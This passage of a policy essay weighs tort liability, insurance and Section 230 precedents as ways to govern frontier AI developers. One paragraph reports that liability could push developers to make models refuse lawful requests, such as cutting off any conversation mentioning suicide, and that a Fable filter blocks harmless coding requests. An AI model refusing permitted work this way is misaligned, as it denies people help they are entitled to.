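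Compulsory insurance could correct this, because the insurer would have to pay the full $100m. It would charge about $10m more to cover an untested model than a tested one, so the developer would test. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer tested properly. If it cannot, it has to charge the same price either way, and the developer again has no reason to test. Pricing would also be difficult because insurers have much less experience of AI accidents than of house fires.

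Insurance would also not bring back the model that strict liability drove off the market, because the insurer would add the $6m expected cost of misuse to the premium. Insurance spreads uncertain losses, so it would help a developer that expected to make a small profit but feared that a single accident could ruin it.

Weil proposes combining strict liability with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. For disasters too large to insure, he would use punitive damages. A company could not pay for a global catastrophe after causing one, and courts might not survive to order payment, so Weil would let courts award these damages in smaller cases where the same conduct might have led to a catastrophe. Courts would then have to estimate the probability of a disaster that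 did not happen. If they misjudge ordinary care, they will probably misjudge this probability more badly.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung want liability to play a smaller part, mainly filling gaps until governments regulate frontier AI directly. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues instead that liability deals directly with the main problem. Damages are good at making a company count costs that it would otherwise leave to others, but they are less useful against harms the company cannot pay for, which most worry people who write about AI catastrophes.

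### How far the older laws are a guide

Each rule resembles something that has already happened to a technology company or its customers.

| Rule | Closest older case | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Section 230 | It protects companies that host other people's words, while a model composes its own |
| Known dangers only | The claim that Twitter failed to report an abuse video it had reviewed | Twitter handles millions of strangers' posts, while a developer tests a model that it built |
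| Negligence | The "should have known" standard for hotels that traffickers use | A hotel cannot redesign its guests, but a developer can retrain its model |
| Product liability | Snapchat's speed filter | The filter did one thing, while a chatbot's answers vary with every user |
| Safe harbour | Breach laws that exempt encrypted data | Encryption reliably protects data, and no known step makes a model reliably safe |
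| Strict liability | The closure of Craigslist's personals | Craigslist feared prosecution, while damages are limited to harm that someone can prove |

The usual warning from FOSTA-SESTA is that liability makes companies either remove everything or stop checking what users post. This warning applies less to AI developers, because they build the model rather than host other people's content. A website has to judge each post separately, and reviewing one helps little with the next. A developer can fix a flaw once for every customer, and it has commercial reasons to test its model, because a model that fails is hard to sell. It also cannot plausibly deny having a part in what the model does. A duty of care is therefore more reasonable for a developer than for a website.

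Liability could still have unintended consequences. A developer can over-comply by making its model refuse lawful requests. After the Raine case, the cautious choice might be to end every conversation that mentions suicide, which could cut off people whom the chatbot would have directed to help. Anthropic's new filter for Fable, which resulted from an export order rather than a lawsuit, similarly blocks more harmless requests during coding. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot recall the model or stop others from removing its safeguards. Five years of strict liability might persuade it not to publish at all, and users could switch to foreign models whose makers are harder to sue, a displacement like the one that followed the closure of Backpage.

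Some people draw the opposite lesson from Section 230, that the greater danger is protecting an industry too early. Congress passed the section in 1996, when the commercial web was new, and did not make a major exception until FOSTA-SESTA in 2018. By then, some of the protected companies were among the largest in the world. Proposals to repeal the section have failed so far. The campaign group Fairplay, which supports the AI LEAD Act, blames the harm social media did to children on letting a new technology develop unchecked. "We must not repeat the same mistakes with AI", it wrote, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

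The history supports this argument, except that courts have reduced Section 230's protection without waiting for Congress. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health, though Meta is asking the judge to overturn the verdict under Section 230, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. But the verdict came three decades after Congress granted the immunity, too late to help the young women whom traffickers had sold through Backpage.

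FOSTA-SESTA has also proved hard to change. Senators could not even pass a bill to study its effects on sex workers. Early liability rules may therefore last as long as early immunity. This is a reason to leave ordinary negligence and product liability claims in place while courts work out how they apply to AI. A judge's mistake in one of those cases binds only some courts, and later judges can correct it without a vote in Congress.

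Congress may not wait that long. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and are preparing bills on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The bills would need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, but Hawley's bills and Bessent's testimony suggest that liability is one of the few parts of AI policy on which some members of both parties agree.
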